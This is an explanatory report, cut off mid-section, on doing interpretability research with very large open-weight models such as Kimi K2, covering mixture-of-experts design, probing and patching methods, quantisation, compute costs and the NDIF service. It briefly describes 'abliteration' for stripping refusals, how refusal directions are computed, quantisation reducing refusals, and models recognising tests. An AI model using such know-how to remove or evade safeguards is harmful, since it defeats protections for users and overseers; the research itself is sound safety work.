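# Interpreting the Largest Open-Weight Language Models

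## The models, and what it means to study their internals

A large language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training adjusts a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that store what the model has learned. A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download these weights, even if the training data and code are not public. Since 2024 several companies have published the weights of models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and in July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI published one with 2.8 trillion.

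*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as the attempt to find out what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does, whereas ordinary testing looks only at its answers. Researchers outside the AI companies long had to do this work on much smaller models and hope that the results carried over to larger ones. They can now use the new releases to check whether those results hold.

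### What a download gives that an API does not

A company that keeps its model's weights closed usually sells access through an API. Customers send text and get text back, sometimes with probabilities for the most likely next tokens. The activations, which are the vectors the model computes in each layer for each token, stay on the company's servers. Someone who runs downloaded weights can save any activation, overwrite it while the model is running, or edit the weights themselves.

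CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used both kinds of access. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, queried OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud-based APIs. It downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. Either method was enough for CAISI, which only wanted answers to test questions, but an interpretability researcher would have had no access to the closed models' internals. CAISI also warns that people who host an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, for instance by "abliteration", which removes the model's tendency to refuse requests. Abliteration edits the model's internals, so it needs the same access as interpretability research.

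Developers seldom publish training data, and releases differ in whether they include the base model, meaning the weights before the company trained the model to follow instructions and hold conversations. Researchers need both the base and post-trained weights to check by comparison whether post-training introduced a behaviour. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025), Moonshot's report on its first trillion-parameter model, announced the release of both. The later *Kimi K2.5* (2026) refers to post-trained checkpoints.

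### One token through a mixture-of-experts layer

All the models discussed here are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, which has 7,168 numbers in Kimi K2. Each layer first runs attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Both add their results to the residual stream. In a dense model, the feed-forward part is one large network that every token uses in full. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model splits it into many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them.

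In Kimi K2 this goes as follows. The router, a small learned layer, takes a normalised copy of the token's vector and computes one score for each of the layer's 384 experts. The eight experts with the highest scores run; the other 376 do nothing for this token. A ninth, the shared expert, runs for every token. The layer weights the outputs of the chosen eight by their rescaled scores and adds everything to the stream:

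h′ = h + S(x) + g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g₈E₈(x)

Here h is the stream before this step, x its normalised copy, S the shared expert, E₁ to E₈ the chosen experts and g₁ to g₈ their weights. The next layer has its own router, which chooses from that layer's own 384 experts. A later section covers what individual experts specialise in, if anything.

Nearly all of Kimi K2's parameters are in its routed experts. Of the model's 61 layers, 60 have routed experts, with 384 in each layer and 23,040 in total. Each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 weights, about 44 million in all, so together the routed experts hold about 1.01 trillion of the model's 1.04 trillion parameters. Each token passes through only 8 routed experts per layer, or 480 in total. MoE developers therefore quote two sizes: total parameters (1.04 trillion here), which must all be in memory because the router may select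 any expert, and active parameters (32.6 billion), which are used to process one token.

Developers build models this way because training them takes less computation. In small-scale experiments, Bai and colleagues held the number of active experts fixed and varied the total. A model with eight times as many experts as it used needed 1.69 times as much computation to reach the same validation loss as one with 48 times as many.

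Some newer models are designed in ways that complicate interpreting their activations. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running Moonshot's Kimi K3 efficiently, describes the model's router, which picks 16 of 896 experts by their score plus a correction for each expert, but weights their outputs by the scores alone. Such corrections spread the work evenly, so an expert may run for a token partly because it would otherwise have been idle. The list of chosen experts is therefore a noisy indicator of how the model represents the token.

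In the first three MoE layers of DeepSeek's V4 models, a fixed hash function chooses experts based only on the token's identity (DeepSeek-AI, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4*). A given token always goes to the same experts, whatever the sentence around it, so routing in these layers carries no information about context.

The residual stream has changed too. DeepSeek-V4 widens it fourfold: each token has four parallel vectors, and learned mappings determine what each layer reads from them, how they mix, and where the layer's output goes. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes Kimi K3's layers as also reading the residual streams of earlier layers through an attention score. Most interpretability tools rely on each token having a single vector to which every layer adds. A researcher studying V4 must first choose which of the four vectors to read, or read all four together as 28,672 numbers.

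### The models

The table covers the releases that matter most for this kind of work. The figures for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 come from Bai and colleagues' side-by-side comparison, those for GLM-5 from *GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026), and those for the V4 model from DeepSeek-AI. The Kimi K3 figures come from Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. For the two Llama models, Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b, the table uses the specifications that Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI published.

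| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Layers | Routed experts per MoE layer | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 405B | 405B | 126 | none (dense) | July 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 671B | 37B | 61 | 256 | December 2024 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 400B | 17B | 48 | 128 | April 2025 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 235B | 22B | 94 | 128 | April 2025 |
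| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 1.04T | 32.6B | 61 | 384 | July 2025 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 117B | 5.1B | 36 | 128 | August 2025 |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | 744B | 40B | 80 | 256 | February 2026 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6T | 49B | 61 | 384 | by June 2026 (preview) |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8T | 104B | 93 | 896 | July 2026 |

The largest model, Kimi K3, has almost seven times as many total parameters as Llama 3.1 405B. But Llama, an older dense model, uses nearly four times as many parameters to process each token.

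The rows are also not fully independent, because some of the models are closely related. Bai and colleagues say that Kimi K2 follows a design similar to DeepSeek-V3's, with the same number of layers and the same form of attention. Lockwood records in his notes on Kimi K2.5 that it uses K2 as its backbone. A result that appears in both DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 has therefore held across two training runs, but this is little evidence that it holds across different architectures.

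### How close to the frontier

People use the term "frontier-class" loosely for these models, but it can be measured by how many months they lag behind the best closed models in performance. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. It was published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. On the institute's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, the gap was 8 points, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points.

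Epoch's table shows how rough such a figure is for any single model. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scores 158.2. But the confidence interval for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3 and overlaps with that of GPT-5.5, so the average over many models is more reliable than a comparison of any two.

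CAISI's result for GLM-5.2 is somewhat less favorable. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release on 16 June 2026, and found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in December 2025. On cyber tasks, CAISI found it level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before GLM-5.2, in February 2026.

The measured lag depends a good deal on the choice of test. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and the newer Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. On PortBench, a programming benchmark that CAISI keeps private, they scored 41.7% and 60.7%. Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but CAISI found it well below even Opus 4.6 on the private test. Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, knowingly or not, so the private result deserves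 more weight, and a lag estimated mostly from public benchmarks is probably too short.

Two other estimates fall in the same range. DeepSeek-AI estimates that V4-Pro's reasoning is about three to six months behind that of the best models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on Epoch's test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Llama 3.1 405B, by contrast, took more than a year to match GPT-4 on the benchmark used in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*

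None of these measurements includes Kimi K3. Moonshot concedes in its launch post that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but the results in its benchmark table vary by test. K3 beats both on BrowseComp, a web-research test (91.2 against 88.0 and 90.4), and is ten points behind Fable 5 on the exam-style HLE without tools. Moonshot ran most of these tests itself.

"Frontier-class" thus means roughly where the best closed models stood four to seven months ago, and only the newest open-weight models meet that standard. Because interpretability studies take time, many examine older models. GLM-5 scores 146.6 on Epoch's index, Kimi K2 Thinking 145.6 and gpt-oss-120b 140.8, all far below GPT-5.5.

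### The methods

Five techniques recur in the studies. The prompt "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of", which a competent model completes with "Paris", can illustrate all five.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to read a property from a model's activations. For example, a researcher could record a middle layer's activations on a thousand sentences about French landmarks and a thousand about Italian ones, then fit a boundary between the two groups. If the boundary also sorts new sentences correctly, the layer contains information about the country. Barez and colleagues caution that the presence of information must be interpreted carefully, since a model may contain information it never uses.

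Steering changes the activations instead of reading them. The researcher computes a direction v, often the average activation on one kind of text minus the average on another, and adds a multiple of it to the activation h while the model runs, giving h + αv. With a direction for "French minus English", the model might continue in French after the word "Paris". A change in behaviour is evidence that the direction has an effect. But almost any direction will disrupt the model's output if α is too large, so a careful study also tries random directions for comparison.

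In activation patching, a researcher replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another run. Suppose the model is also run on "The Colosseum stands in the city of". If replacing the layer 20 activation for "Eiffel Tower" with the one for "Colosseum" makes the model answer "Rome", then the "Colosseum" activation carried the identity of the landmark. Repeating the swap at every layer and word maps where the information travels.

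A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained on a large store of the model's activations. It learns a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, d₃, …, with far more directions than an activation has numbers. It rebuilds each activation x as a sum b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, in which nearly all the coefficients a are zero. Each direction is a feature, and one might be active almost only on mentions of Paris. The main advantage over a probe is that researchers don't have to decide beforehand what to look for. Barez and colleagues date the first use of SAEs on models with billions of parameters to mid-2024.

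The logit lens takes the model's output layer, which normally turns the last activation into a prediction, and applies it to an activation from an earlier layer. Halfway through the model, the best match for our sentence might be "France", and only some layers later "Paris". The method needs no training and little compute, but it works only to the extent that the middle layers represent information in the same format as the last one. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 have altered residual streams, which casts some doubt on that assumption.

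### A hundred times larger

A finding from a small model may not hold in one a hundred times larger. How much larger a model is can depend on whether one counts all its parameters or only the active ones. Compared with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, Kimi K2 has 130 times as many parameters in total but only four times as many active ones, while Llama 3.1 405B is about fifty times as large on either count.

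Models also rarely differ only in size. If a result from the small Llama fails in Kimi K2, the cause may be the scale, the mixture-of-experts architecture, the training data or Moonshot's post-training, and the failure alone is not enough to identify which. Models within one family differ in fewer of these ways, which is why the dense Llama models remain useful despite their age. DeepSeek-V4 also comes in two sizes, Flash with 284 billion parameters and Pro with 1.6 trillion, but Pro is less than six times as large as Flash.

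A finding from a small model may also hold only partly in a large one. A probe may read the same property in both models but at a different relative depth, or the direction that steers the small model may have no effect in the large one. Some behaviours, such as recognising that a conversation is a test, hardly occur in small models, so researchers have to study them in large ones.

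## What it costs to run, probe and record a model of this size

To check whether a finding from a small model holds in a large one, a researcher first needs enough GPUs, the chips that run these models, to fit the large model's weights in their fast memory. The compute and storage needed then depend on how much text the model processes and how many of its activations the researcher keeps. A few short formulas give rough values for all of this. Kimi K2, the example used here, has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32.6 billion of them active for each token, 61 layers and a residual stream of 7,168 numbers.

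### Memory

The memory for the weights is

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter

At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, Kimi K2 takes up 2.08 terabytes (TB). It takes up half that at 8 bits and a quarter at 4 bits. Researchers usually rent GPUs by the node, a server with eight GPUs joined by fast links. Nvidia's H100 has 80 GB of memory, or 640 GB per node, and the newer H200 has 141 GB, or 1,128 GB per node.

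| Model | Bits per parameter | Weights | Nodes of 8 × 80 GB | Nodes of 8 × 141 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 16 | 2,080 GB | 4 | 2 |
| Kimi K2 | 8 | 1,040 GB | 2 | 1 |
| Kimi K2 | 4 | 520 GB | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16 | 1,342 GB | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 671 GB | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4 | 336 GB | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16 | 810 GB | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8 | 405 GB | 1 | 1 |
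| Llama 3.1 405B | 4 | 203 GB | 1 | 1 |

These are minimum numbers, because memory must hold more than the weights. Kimi K2 at 8 bits leaves 88 GB free on an H200 node. That space has to hold the attention cache, which stores data about every earlier token so that the model doesn't have to recompute it. In Kimi K2's published configuration, the cache has 576 numbers per token in each layer. At 16 bits, that is about 70 kB per token, or 9 GB for a text of 128,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 405B, which uses an older form of attention, needs 66 GB for the same text.

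The mixture-of-experts design doesn't reduce the memory needed for the weights, because the router may pick any expert. When the model processes many tokens at once, few experts stay idle. If the router spread its choices evenly, 100 tokens would use 88% of a layer's experts, and 1,000 would use practically all of them.

The design saves computation. A forward pass (one run of the model from input to prediction) takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per active parameter for each token. That is about 65 billion operations per token for Kimi K2 and 810 billion for the dense Llama 3.1 405B. Kimi K2 therefore needs about a twelfth of Llama's computation per token, though it needs 2.6 times as much memory.

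In practice the saving is smaller. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (NVIDIA, 2026) found that matrix multiplications took about 70% of training time for the 405B Llama, but under 50% for DeepSeek-V3. Much of DeepSeek-V3's remaining time was spent routing tokens and starting many small operations that leave the GPU partly idle.

### Whether findings survive quantisation

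Fitting Kimi K2 on a single node requires quantisation, which means storing the weights at lower precision. In the simplest scheme, a group of weights shares a scale s, and each weight w is stored as the whole number nearest to w/s. With 4 bits, these numbers run from −8 to 7. If the largest weight in a group is 0.7, then s is 0.1, and a weight of 0.26 is stored as 3, which represents 0.3. With 8 bits, the numbers go up to 127, and the same weight is rounded to 0.259.

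Rounding a model's weights usually changes its benchmark scores little. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a different family of open-source models, gives scores for two rounded versions of one model. The first, with its routed experts at 8 bits, averaged 0.05 points above the 16-bit original on three benchmarks. The second, with everything except the shared expert at 8 bits, was only 6 GiB smaller than the first (358 GiB against 364) and scored 0.88 points below the original. The choice of which weights to round therefore matters, and the developers released the first version.

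Benchmarks measure only a model's answers, which could stay the same even if its activations changed. Researchers have tested this directly on small models, and the results depend on the method.

Probes still work well after a model is quantised. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful requests, personal data and other safety-related properties, then applied the same probes to quantised copies. Duan scored them by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Across 840 comparisons, using several 8-bit and 4-bit methods, the median loss in AUC was between 0.002 and 0.006, depending on the type of quantisation. No probe fell below 0.70, the threshold Duan had set in advance for calling a probe unusable. Fine-tuning did much more damage, lowering AUC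 by at least 0.05 in over 40% of the fine-tuning comparisons.

SAE features are more fragile. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, passed activations from the original and the rounded Gemma-2-2B through the same SAE, and counted a feature as surviving if its activity in the two versions correlated above 0.9. Of the active features, 99.1% survived at 8 bits, 51.3% at 6 bits, and 12.4% at 4 bits.

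The 4-bit figure is probably too pessimistic for real releases. Duan used plain rounding with one scale for each row of weights, which raised the model's perplexity, a measure of its prediction error, by 46%, and nobody would publish a model with that much damage. The 6-bit result is more worrying, because perplexity rose by only 4% while about half of the features fell below the threshold. Most of those features were degraded rather than lost, with correlations between 0.5 and 0.9.

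In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) tested how simulated quantization affects the refusal direction of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is like the directions researchers use in steering. The refusal direction is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. The cosine similarity between the original model's direction and the quantized copy's was 0.9999 at 8 bits and 0.9647 at 4 bits, where 1 means the directions are identical.

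Even 0.9647 sounds high, but two estimates of the same direction from different prompts also disagree a little, and one has to know by how much. Suppose a researcher splits n prompts of each kind into two halves and computes the direction from each half. The expected cosine between the two is about

1 / (1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ²/d

where d is the width of the activations and ρ is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. With Varshney's 89 prompts of each kind this gives 0.982, and the halves agreed to 0.980 when measured inside the 4-bit model. So 0.9647 is lower than sampling error can explain, and the direction had turned by about 15 degrees. Another group had reported a cosine of 0.996 for Llama-2-7B as a sign that the refusal direction survives quantisation. Varshney objects that nobody can judge this without the number of prompts, which that paper did not give.

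It is unclear whether a rotation of 15 degrees matters for steering. Varshney collected 45,000 completions to test whether interventions from the original model still work on the quantised one, but withheld the refusal rates because the method for detecting refusals had not been checked against human judgement. Quantisation can change behaviour. Varshney cites a study by Kadadekar in which 4-bit models refused 12 to 68 percentage points less often while maintaining the quality of their answers.

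On this evidence, 8-bit quantisation is fairly safe, but 4-bit quantisation needs checking for any analysis finer than a probe. However, the models tested had at most 7 billion parameters, and there seems to be no such test on a model with hundreds of billions. The effects of quantisation differ even between small models. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found that it changed the redundancy between neurons in Phi-2 but hardly affected it in Llama-2-7B.

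Large MoE models also carry a risk that these dense models do not. If two experts have almost equal scores for a token, a tiny change in the token's vector can swap one for the other. The 4-bit releases of *K2-Horizon* for Apple computers keep the routers at 16 bits, which protects the routers' weights but not the vectors that reach them.

A researcher can avoid much of this by computing the probe, direction or SAE on the quantised model itself and making claims only about that model. Some releases have no more precise version to compare with. For example, DeepSeek published V3's weights in an 8-bit format.

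### Splitting the model across GPUs

No single GPU can hold Kimi K2 even at 4 bits, so the software has to split it across several GPUs. Most setups combine more than one way of splitting it.

Tensor parallelism cuts each large weight matrix into pieces. Every GPU works on every token but computes only part of the result, and the GPUs then exchange and combine their parts. Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layers. With two nodes, the first might hold layers 1 to 31 and the second layers 32 to 61. Expert parallelism keeps each expert whole and distributes the experts across GPUs. With eight GPUs, each would hold 48 of the 384 experts in every layer, and tokens would go to the GPUs that hold their chosen experts and then return.

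All of this requires communication, and according to NVIDIA, links between nodes are five to ten times slower than links within a node. DeepSeek-V3's experts span several nodes, and traffic to and from them can take up to 60% of training time without optimisation. A version that fits on one node is therefore faster as well as cheaper, which makes it more tempting to use 4-bit quantisation.

The split also determines where a researcher can find an activation. Under tensor parallelism, a layer's output exists in full only after the GPUs have combined their parts. Under pipeline parallelism, the activations of layers 20 and 50 may be on different machines. An expert's output exists only on the GPU that holds that expert.

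Many interpretability tools are designed for a model that fits on one GPU. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, built the logit lens and steering into tensor-parallel inference and used them on models up to Llama 3.1 70B, on four GPUs with 48 GB each. Their code saves each token's vectors during generation and applies the output layer only at the end. Tracing 100 tokens on the 8B Llama took 4 seconds, compared with 166 seconds for their reimplementation of an older tool that runs the model again for each layer. They tested only dense models, so they did not have to collect anything from experts on different GPUs.

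### Recording activations

Two formulas cover most recording jobs:

computation = 2 × active parameters × tokens

disk space = tokens × width × layers × bytes per number

Probing takes little compute or storage. For example, running 2,000 sentences of 20 tokens through Kimi K2 takes 2.6 × 10¹⁵ operations, and an H100 can do up to about 10¹⁵ per second at 16 bits. Saving the last token's vector at every layer takes 1.7 GB. The probe for one layer has 7,168 weights and a constant, so a laptop can train it. Loading the model takes much longer than the experiment.

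An SAE needs far more data, usually billions of tokens. Running 3 billion tokens through Kimi K2 takes about 2.0 × 10²⁰ operations. At 16 bits per number, each activation vector takes up 14,336 bytes, so storing the vectors for every token takes 43 TB for one layer and 2.6 petabytes (PB) for all 61.

The computation formula omits the work of comparing each token with all the earlier ones, which is minor for texts of a thousand tokens but not for very long ones. *Kimi K2* reports that doubling the number of attention heads would raise computation by 83% at a length of 128,000 tokens. This implies that attention already accounts for most of the computation at that length, so the formula greatly underestimates the total.

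Training the SAE takes about a twelfth of the compute needed to record its training data. An SAE with 65,536 features has an encoder and a decoder of 7,168 × 65,536 weights each, about 0.94 billion in all. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, because it includes a backward pass, so training on 3 billion tokens takes 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations.

Training one SAE for each of the 61 layers on the same recording would take 1.0 × 10²¹ operations, five times as many as the run itself. A researcher who wants only one layer can stop each forward pass there, which for layer 30 halves the compute needed for recording.

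Disk speed can also limit training. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would finish the single SAE in about 12 hours, but it would have to read 43 TB in that time, or about 1 GB per second. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum et al., 2024) reports that training one SAE on Google's Gemma 2 9B without waiting for data required reading more than 1 GiB per second from disk.

Gemma Scope is a useful yardstick because its coverage is so broad. Its more than 400 SAEs cover three places in every layer of the 2B and 9B models and a few layers of the 27B model, and there are over 2,000 SAEs counting variants at different levels of sparsity. The project stored about 22 PB (20 pebibytes) of activations and used over 20% of the computation that went into training GPT-3, roughly 300 times the computation for the run of 3 billion tokens through Kimi K2. For its successor, released in December 2025 for Gemma 3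 models of at most 27 billion parameters, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 PB.

A recording from Kimi K2 need not be large by the standards of existing work. The model has over a hundred times as many parameters as Gemma 2 9B, but its residual stream is only twice as wide. Gemma Scope stored Gemma 2 9B's activations at 32 bits, so a Kimi K2 vector stored at 16 bits takes up the same disk space. Gemma Scope was expensive because of how much of the model it covered.

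They also calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than running the model again. The argument for storing them is stronger for Kimi K2, because a vector of the same size takes about 3.6 times as much computation to produce. Training the SAE while the model runs makes sense if disk space is short, or if the researcher already knows the exact settings and will not need a second attempt.

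### Patching every layer and position

Recording needs one pass over the text, but activation patching needs a new run for every swap. To test each layer at each position of a prompt with n tokens, a researcher has to run the model 61 × n times, and each run processes n tokens. The cost is

2 × active parameters × layers × n²

The Eiffel Tower prompt has about ten tokens, so this takes 610 runs and only 6,100 tokens. A prompt of 1,000 tokens takes 61,000 runs and 4.0 × 10¹⁸ operations. A transcript of 10,000 tokens, which is ordinary for a model that works as an agent, takes 610,000 runs and 6.1 billion tokens. A single sweep of that transcript would take twice as much compute as the recording run for the SAE.

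With careful programming, a researcher can cut this to about a quarter by reusing results from the layers before the swap and from earlier positions, which the swap doesn't change. But one prompt pair is rarely enough to support a general claim, and swapping the outputs of single experts means testing 480 of them for each token, compared with 61 layers.

Attribution patching replaces most of these runs with an estimate. Let m be a number that measures the answer, such as the model's score for "Rome" minus its score for "Paris". A backward pass works from the output back to the input and computes the gradient ∂m/∂h for every activation h, which gives the change in m for a very small change in h. If h′ is the activation from the other prompt, the effect of swapping it in is roughly

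(h′ − h) · ∂m/∂h

One backward pass gives the gradients for all layers and positions, so the method needs a forward pass on each of the two prompts and a backward pass on one. For 1,000 tokens, this takes about 2.0 × 10¹⁴ operations, roughly 20,000 times fewer than the full sweep.

The estimate assumes that m changes linearly between h and h′, but a real swap is often too large for that to hold. The problem is worse in MoE models because the gradient assumes that the same eight experts keep running, so if the swap would send the token to different experts, the estimate misses the effect of that change. Attribution patching is best used to find a few hundred promising places, which can then be tested with actual patches.

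### Why backward passes are harder

When a model only runs forward, the software can discard each layer's intermediate results, or activations, as soon as the next layer has its input. A backward pass needs them, so they have to stay in memory. Training Llama 405B on a sequence of 8,000 tokens takes about 810 GB for the weights and 5,575 GB for the activations, according to NVIDIA. The optimiser and the gradients of the weights take another 6,480 GB, but attribution patching needs neither because it doesn't change the weights.

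The usual remedy is to store only each layer's input and recompute the rest when the backward pass reaches that layer. For Kimi K2, the layer inputs for 8,192 tokens take up 7 GB. Recomputation adds about one forward pass, which is small compared with what attribution patching saves.

A harder problem is that fast software for running these models often has no backward pass. Inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang use specialized GPU routines, called kernels, for 8-bit and 4-bit weights, and many of these compute only the forward pass. Gradients can in principle pass through a layer with 4-bit weights, but somebody has to write the kernel for it. Otherwise the researcher has to convert the weights back to 16 bits, and Kimi K2 then needs four H100 nodes instead of one. Converting one layer at a time avoids the need for extra nodes but is slow. If the engine also rounds the activations, the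 true gradient of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere, so the software has to skip that step when it computes gradients.

Training software does support the backward pass. NVIDIA's Megatron Core, for example, trains MoE models in 8-bit and 4-bit formats. But it is designed to update weights as fast as possible, so researchers have to add their own code for reading and swapping activations.

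### What it costs in dollars

GPU rents rose sharply during 2026. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in early August, using Silicon Data figures, that the rent of an H100 had risen from just under $2 an hour in January to close to $3 (*Какая амортизация GPU?*, 2026). The cloud company Nebius charges more for on-demand rental, with hourly rates from 1 October 2026 of $4.50 for an H100, $5.40 for an H200 and $8.50 for the newer B200, according to a customer notice reported in Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. By late October the rent of an H200 had more than doubled since January, though two reports of the same data give different increases, 143% in *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) and 160% in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

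Nebius charges $36 an hour for an H100 node and $43.20 for an H200 node. At these rates, running Kimi K2 at 4 bits costs at least $36 an hour. At 16 bits it costs $86.40 an hour on two H200 nodes or $144 on four H100 nodes.

The table shows the cost of the jobs above at the H200 rate, excluding disk space. It assumes that the GPUs reach 40% of their peak speed, which is optimistic for an MoE model. At 10%, every figure would be four times as high. A later section covers the throughput that Goodfire, an interpretability company, measured for Kimi K2 Thinking.

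| Job on a model of Kimi K2's shape | Operations | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 3 billion tokens to record activations | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 136 | $730 |
| Train one SAE with 65,536 features | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 12 | $63 |
| Train one such SAE for each of 61 layers | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 720 | $3,900 |
| Full patching sweep, 1,000 tokens | 4.0 × 10¹⁸ | 2.8 | $15 |
| Full patching sweep, 10,000 tokens | 4.0 × 10²⁰ | 276 | $1,500 |
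| Attribution patching, 10,000 tokens | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | under 0.01 | under $0.01 |

A university group can afford most of these costs. For small experiments, the main expense is idle time. A probe or a round of attribution patching takes only a few seconds, but nobody can rent eight GPUs for that short a time. The group also pays while the weights load, while a researcher fixes a bug, and overnight. A single H200 node costs about $7,250 for a week, whether or not it is in use.

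## NDIF: remote experiments on shared hardware

Research groups can avoid paying for idle GPUs by sharing a node that already has the model loaded. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a free service that runs large open-weight models on its own GPUs. Researchers send it short programs that read or change the models' activations.

According to NDIF, a team at Northeastern University led by the computer scientist David Bau develops the service with a grant from the US National Science Foundation. *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*, from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois, puts the grant at $9 million. NCSA provides the computers. Users of the service need a US affiliation or a US collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, but anyone can run the software on their own hardware.

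### The GPUs and the models

In June 2026, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* listed one node with eight H200 GPUs and six nodes with four A40s each. The A40 is an older Nvidia GPU with 48 GB of memory. The nodes belong to Delta, an NCSA cluster. NDIF originally planned to use a different cluster, DeltaAI, which NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* still named in 2026. A DeltaAI node has four GPUs with 96 GB each, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Hardware and Network*. The total of 384 GB is too little for Llama 3.1 405B even at 8 bits, so the H200 node is a clear improvement.

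The June page showed a selection of four models. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B were "hot", which presumably means that their weights were in GPU memory. Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1 were "warm", so the server probably had to load them first. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, was the largest at 671 billion parameters. Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, had illustrated the plan with a one-trillion-parameter model, but none of the four was that large. NDIF keeps the full list on a status page and, in *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, also offers to deploy models on demand.

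The H200 node has 1,128 GB of memory. The table shows the highest precision (16, 8 or 4 bits) at which it can hold each model from the background section.

| Model | Highest precision that fits | Weights | Memory left |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 16 bits | 234 GB | 894 GB |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 bits | 470 GB | 658 GB |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16 bits | 800 GB | 328 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16 bits | 810 GB | 318 GB |
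| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 bits | 671 GB | 457 GB |
| GLM-5 | 8 bits | 744 GB | 384 GB |
| Kimi K2 | 8 bits | 1,040 GB | 88 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4 bits | 800 GB | 328 GB |
| Kimi K3 | none | 1,400 GB at 4 bits | – |

Only Kimi K3 is too large for the node at every precision. The node has enough memory for a trillion-parameter model, and Kimi K2 at 4 bits would use less than half of it. The harder problem is fitting several large models on the same node. Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits and DeepSeek-R1 at 8 bits need 1,481 GB together, so they cannot both be loaded at once, which may be why both were only warm. The 70B Llama needs 140 GB at 16 bits and fits on one of the A40 nodes.

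### One experiment, step by step

Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, an open-source Python library from the same team. It extends PyTorch, the software in which most language models run. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe both systems in a paper that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. One of their examples is an activation patch on Llama 3.1 8B. It copies the layer 5 activation for "Colosseum" into a prompt about the Louvre, and the model then answers "Rome" instead of "Paris". In simplified form, the code looks like this:

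```
model = LanguageModel("Llama-3.1-8B")        # structure only, no weights

prompts = ["The Colosseum is located in the city of",
           "The Louvre is located in the city of"]

with model.trace(prompts, remote=True):
    v = layer[5].output[prompt 0, "Colosseum"]
    layer[5].output[prompt 1, "Louvre"] = v
    scores = model.output[prompt 1, last token].save()

print(most_likely_token(scores))             # "Rome"
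```

The first line downloads only the model's configuration. NNsight uses it to build an empty copy with all the layers and the shapes of their weight matrices, which takes up almost no memory.

The three lines inside the block do not run at this point. In the design that the paper describes, NNsight records them as an intervention graph, a list of operations with links that show which result feeds into which operation. The model's own computation is also a graph, with values V (such as activations) and operations A (such as layers). The researcher's code adds new values V′ and operations A′, and two kinds of link connect the two graphs:

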